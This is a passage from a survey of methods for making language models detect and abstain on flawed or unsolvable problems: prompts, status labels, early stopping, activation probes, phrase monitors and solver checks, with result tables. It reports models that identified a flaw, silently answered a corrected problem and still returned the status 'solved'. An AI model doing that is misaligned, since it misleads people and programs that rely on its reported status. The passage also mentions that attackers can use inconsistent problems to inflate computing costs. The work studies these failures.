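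The biased prompt is accurate for this dataset, where 78% of the problems are unsolvable, but it would be false for most homework. The conditioned prompt already contains most of the diagnosis. Without results on solvable problems, we can't tell whether the models checked for the contradiction described in the prompt or just assumed it was there.

*FlowEdit* tells the model in a prompt that the problem contains conflicting or ambiguous conditions, and asks for an answer under each valid interpretation rather than just abstention. For the club with ten or twenty members, a good reply would give both $50 and $100, which amounts to two flagged repairs. Prompts like these work only while they are present, which *AbstentionOPSD* gives as a reason to retrain the model instead.

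### Giving the model a label for flawed problems

The most recent test of such a change uses engineering problems, not arithmetic word problems. In September and October 2026, Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one inconsistent problem in each pair. The prompt didn't mention flaws, but it required every reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 between them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still gave the status "solved".

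One problem describes a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the text says a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower. Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, set the gauge reading aside and calculated the rest. An engineer reading the reply would see this repair, but a program that reads only the status would not. In five of the 11 cases, the model mentioned the repair only in its prose, not in the structured part of the reply.

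"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has just solved a corrected version. Yang and Wang therefore replaced it with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the model to look for one. They compared the two formats on four Anthropic models:

| Model | Flawed rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed rejected, "flawed" | Sound solved, "cannot solve" | Sound solved, "flawed" |
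| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

This suggests that the main obstacle for Opus 5 was how to report the flaw, since it had mentioned the flaw in all its earlier misses. Opus 4.8 also reached 30 of 30, but it had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses. Reporting therefore can't be the whole explanation for Opus 4.8, and the new format probably also made it check the problem.

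The size of the effect is uncertain. With the "cannot solve" format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the run shown here. Yang and Wang could not determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results vary that much between runs.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Long traces on flawed problems take time and cost money. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inducing Overthink* that someone could deliberately use incomplete or inconsistent problems to run up a service's computing costs. Early stopping ends a trace before the model would end it. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general procedure. At certain points, a program estimates whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. If it is, the program inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer.

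Dynasor-CoT makes this estimate from repeated answers. According to *TERMINATOR* (2026), it interrupts the reasoning at regular token intervals and adds a sentence written as if the model had suddenly found the answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reproduces the wording. The model completes the added sentence with a trial answer, and if the same answer keeps coming up, the program stops the reasoning. The idea, from *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), is that a model that is certain is probably near its final answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

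DEER ends the reasoning when the model's confidence in a single trial answer exceeds a threshold. It interrupts at words such as "wait", asks for an answer and calculates the confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so confidence alone can be a poor guide to when to stop. On sound problems from MATH, accuracy was higher with a simpler rule that stops if the model itself ends its reasoning after giving a trial answer.

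Both methods were designed for answerable questions. On the Zaid problem, a model that gives −$200 three times in a row would meet Dynasor-CoT's stopping condition, because the method checks only whether the answers agree. The method can still return an abstention if the trial answer is "I don't know".

Liu and colleagues tested Dynasor-CoT and DEER on their five reasoning models, using the mostly incomplete problems in SUM. Both methods interrupted the reasoning at "wait". Dynasor-CoT stopped it after three identical answers, and DEER stopped it when confidence exceeded 0.95. Dynasor-CoT raised abstention by 12 to 35 percentage points and DEER by 3 to 16. Excessive length is only part of the problem, though, because both methods also led to more made-up answers. This means some traces that would have run out of tokens ended in an invented number instead.

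A model could also decide whether to answer before it starts solving. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes a format in which the model first judges whether the text contains enough information and must stop at once if it doesn't. This suits incomplete problems, but for the Zaid problem the model would have to do most of the arithmetic during the initial judgement.

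### Monitoring the reasoning and stepping in

Liu and colleagues' own method combines early stopping with a warning to the model. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the reasoning into segments, for example at "wait".
2. After each segment, a probe estimates from the model's activations how likely it is that the question is unanswerable.
3. If the estimate exceeds a threshold (0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP), the program adds an instruction. It says that the question may lack information and forbids unstated assumptions. If the reasoning depends on an undefined operation, a missing value or an unspecified condition, the model must stop and write "I don't know".
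4. The program also ends the reasoning early, so that the model doesn't go on searching.

These are the results on SUM for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Method | Abstention on flawed problems | Tokens on flawed problems | Accuracy on sound problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 21.1% | 4,878 | 69.7% |
| DEER | 28.9% | 3,747 | 63.7% |
| Dynasor-CoT | 56.3% | 1,869 | 62.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 73.9% | 2,247 | 67.3% |

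The abstention rates of the other four models rose by 24 to 44 points. On the simpler UMWP word problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate rose from 47.7% to 77.3%, and its accuracy on sound problems barely changed.

The instruction and the early exit do different jobs, as removing each one shows. The figures are percentages for the same model on flawed SUM problems:

| Version | Abstained | Made up an answer | No conclusion |
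| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 |
| Early exit only | 43.5 | 35.2 | 21.3 |
| Instruction only | 49.7 | 16.2 | 34.2 |
| Both | 73.9 | 14.8 | 11.3 |

Early exit alone mainly reduced unfinished replies, and made-up answers became more common. The instruction reduced both. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the effect came from the instruction, with 73.6% abstention from the instruction alone and 75.3% when early exit was added.

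Liu and colleagues also asked the models for an answer just before and just after adding the instruction. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote "I don't know" for 24.5% of questions before the instruction and 80.6% after. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the change came from the instruction. But the instruction includes a hint that something may be missing, so the model may not have recognized the flaw beforehand. Adding the same instruction to every problem, flawed or sound, would show how much the instruction itself contributes.

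They conclude that the intervention improves the reasoning as well as the reply, because both abstentions and correct explanations became more common. But on SUM, the share of abstentions with a correct explanation fell slightly in four of the five models. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it fell from 92% to 84%.

The instruction covers missing information but not contradictions. A model working on the Zaid problem could follow it exactly and still answer −$200, since every value is present. The instruction also forbids guessing, so a model that follows it can't suggest that the donation was meant to be one quarter.

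#### False alarms on unfamiliar problems

A probe may work less well on problems unlike those used to set its threshold. Xie and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' probe with a threshold chosen to stop about 5% of sound GSM8K problems. On Qwen3-14B, it stopped 6% of the sound problems in GSM-MC, but 40% in MiP and 41% in MMLU. A false alarm does less harm in Liu and colleagues' method, where the model can still answer after reading the instruction.

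Xie and colleagues propose counting words in the trace instead. They collected 102 phrases that express doubt or missing information, such as "without the details", by comparing traces on sound and incomplete GSM8K problems. Every 250 tokens, a program calculates

density = number of these phrases so far / number of tokens so far

To set the threshold, the program records the highest density reached in each trace from a set of sound problems. With 100 traces and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 96th-smallest of these values, and the program stops any new trace whose density exceeds it. The 5% limit holds if new sound problems resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

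Averaged over 12 models, this rule stopped the reasoning on 71% to 75% of flawed problems in three of the test sets and 49% in UMWP, where many traces end before the first check. It also stopped the reasoning on 3% to 6% of sound problems. The models' written doubts are therefore useful signs of a flawed problem even when the models don't act on them. But the phrases come from traces on incomplete problems, and Xie and colleagues report no separate results for contradictions. The rule also doesn't determine what to show the reader after the reasoning stops.

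### Checking the problem with a solver

Tian and colleagues take the decision away from the model. In their method, VCSearch, a language model translates the problem into variables and constraints, and a program called Z3 determines whether any values satisfy all the constraints. The Zaid problem might become:

- salary = 6,000
- rent = 2/3 × salary
- donation = 3/4 × (salary − rent)
- left = salary − rent − donation − 700

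Z3 finds a solution with left = −200. The method then checks whether any other answer is possible by excluding the first one. There is none, so this version of the problem passes as sound. If the model also writes

- left ≥ 0

no solution exists and VCSearch rejects the problem. An incomplete problem fails the second check instead. If the text doesn't say how much Zaid gave his daughter, Z3 can exclude one answer and still find another.

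The solver has no built-in facts about money, so the language model has to supply the condition that makes the problem impossible. VCSearch prompts the model to do this by revising a first draft one variable at a time. For each variable, the model corrects the constraints that mention it and adds facts about the world, such as that a number of items can't be negative. The model then compares the old and new versions, along with the solver's result for each, and keeps the better one.

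These are the percentages of flawed problems rejected with a single direct translation and with the full search:

| Model | Inconsistent, direct | Inconsistent, VCSearch | Incomplete, direct | Incomplete, VCSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 62.5 | 41.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.9 | 38.9 | 21.2 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 5.0 | 53.6 | 60.6 | 81.4 |

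The models rejected fewer inconsistent problems with a direct translation than with a simple prompt to work step by step. The solver can't find a contradiction if the translation leaves out one side of it. The full search helped a great deal, but inconsistent problems remained harder than incomplete ones for every model.

The worked example in the published prompt shows how easily a translation can go wrong. A man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, but the text also says the house is then worth only $100,000. The example writes the 150% increase as 0.5 instead of 1.5. The numbers still contradict each other despite this mistake. The example also requires the profit to be at least zero. People can lose money on houses, so this constraint would make the solver reject a consistent problem about a loss.

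The method also wrongly rejects some sound problems. When Tian and colleagues removed the first draft, Qwen2.5 7B rejected 90% of flawed problems but solved only 23% of sound ones, compared with 75% and 78% for the full method. In another test, with equal numbers of flawed and sound problems, adding VCSearch to step-by-step prompting raised the share of flawed problems that Qwen2.5 3B rejected from 51.3% to 76.1%. The published overall scores imply that its score on the sound problems fell from 80.5 to 71.8 out of 100, even though each wrongful rejection still earns half a point. The search also takes longer, and Tian and colleagues tested it only on small models without reasoning training.

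### When the gains outweigh the costs

Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on how common flawed problems are. Suppose it gains g points on flawed problems and loses l points on sound ones. If both kinds of point are equally valuable, it helps overall only when the share of flawed problems exceeds

l / (g + l)

The last column gives this share for some of the results above:

| Remedy | Model | Gain on flawed | Loss on sound | Share of flawed problems needed |
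| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 1.4 | 6% |
| Critical prompt | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.4 | 2.1 | 24% |
| "Flawed" label | Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 19% |
| "Flawed" label | Sonnet 5.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 57% |
| DEER | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.7 | 6.0 | 44% |
| Dynasor-CoT | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.2 | 7.0 | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.8 | 2.5 | 4% |
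| VCSearch | Qwen2.5 3B | 24.8 | 8.7 | 26% |

The studies use different problems and scoring rules, so small differences between rows mean little. The table also leaves out the tokens that early stopping saves. Strohmaier and colleagues found flaws in 9 of the 100 SVAMP problems they sampled. At that rate, only the critical prompt on Qwen2.5-7B and Liu and colleagues' method would have a net benefit among these examples. The figure for Liu and colleagues' method comes from problems in the same collection as the probe's training data.

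The trade-off changes if a confident answer to an impossible problem does more harm than a missed answer to a sound one. Ma and colleagues argue that a small loss of accuracy is acceptable because real users can't be assumed to ask sound questions. A user who doesn't suspect a misprint also has no reason to add a warning about flaws. A developer can avoid this difficulty by including the "flawed" label in every answer format, without claiming that any particular problem is likely to be wrong.
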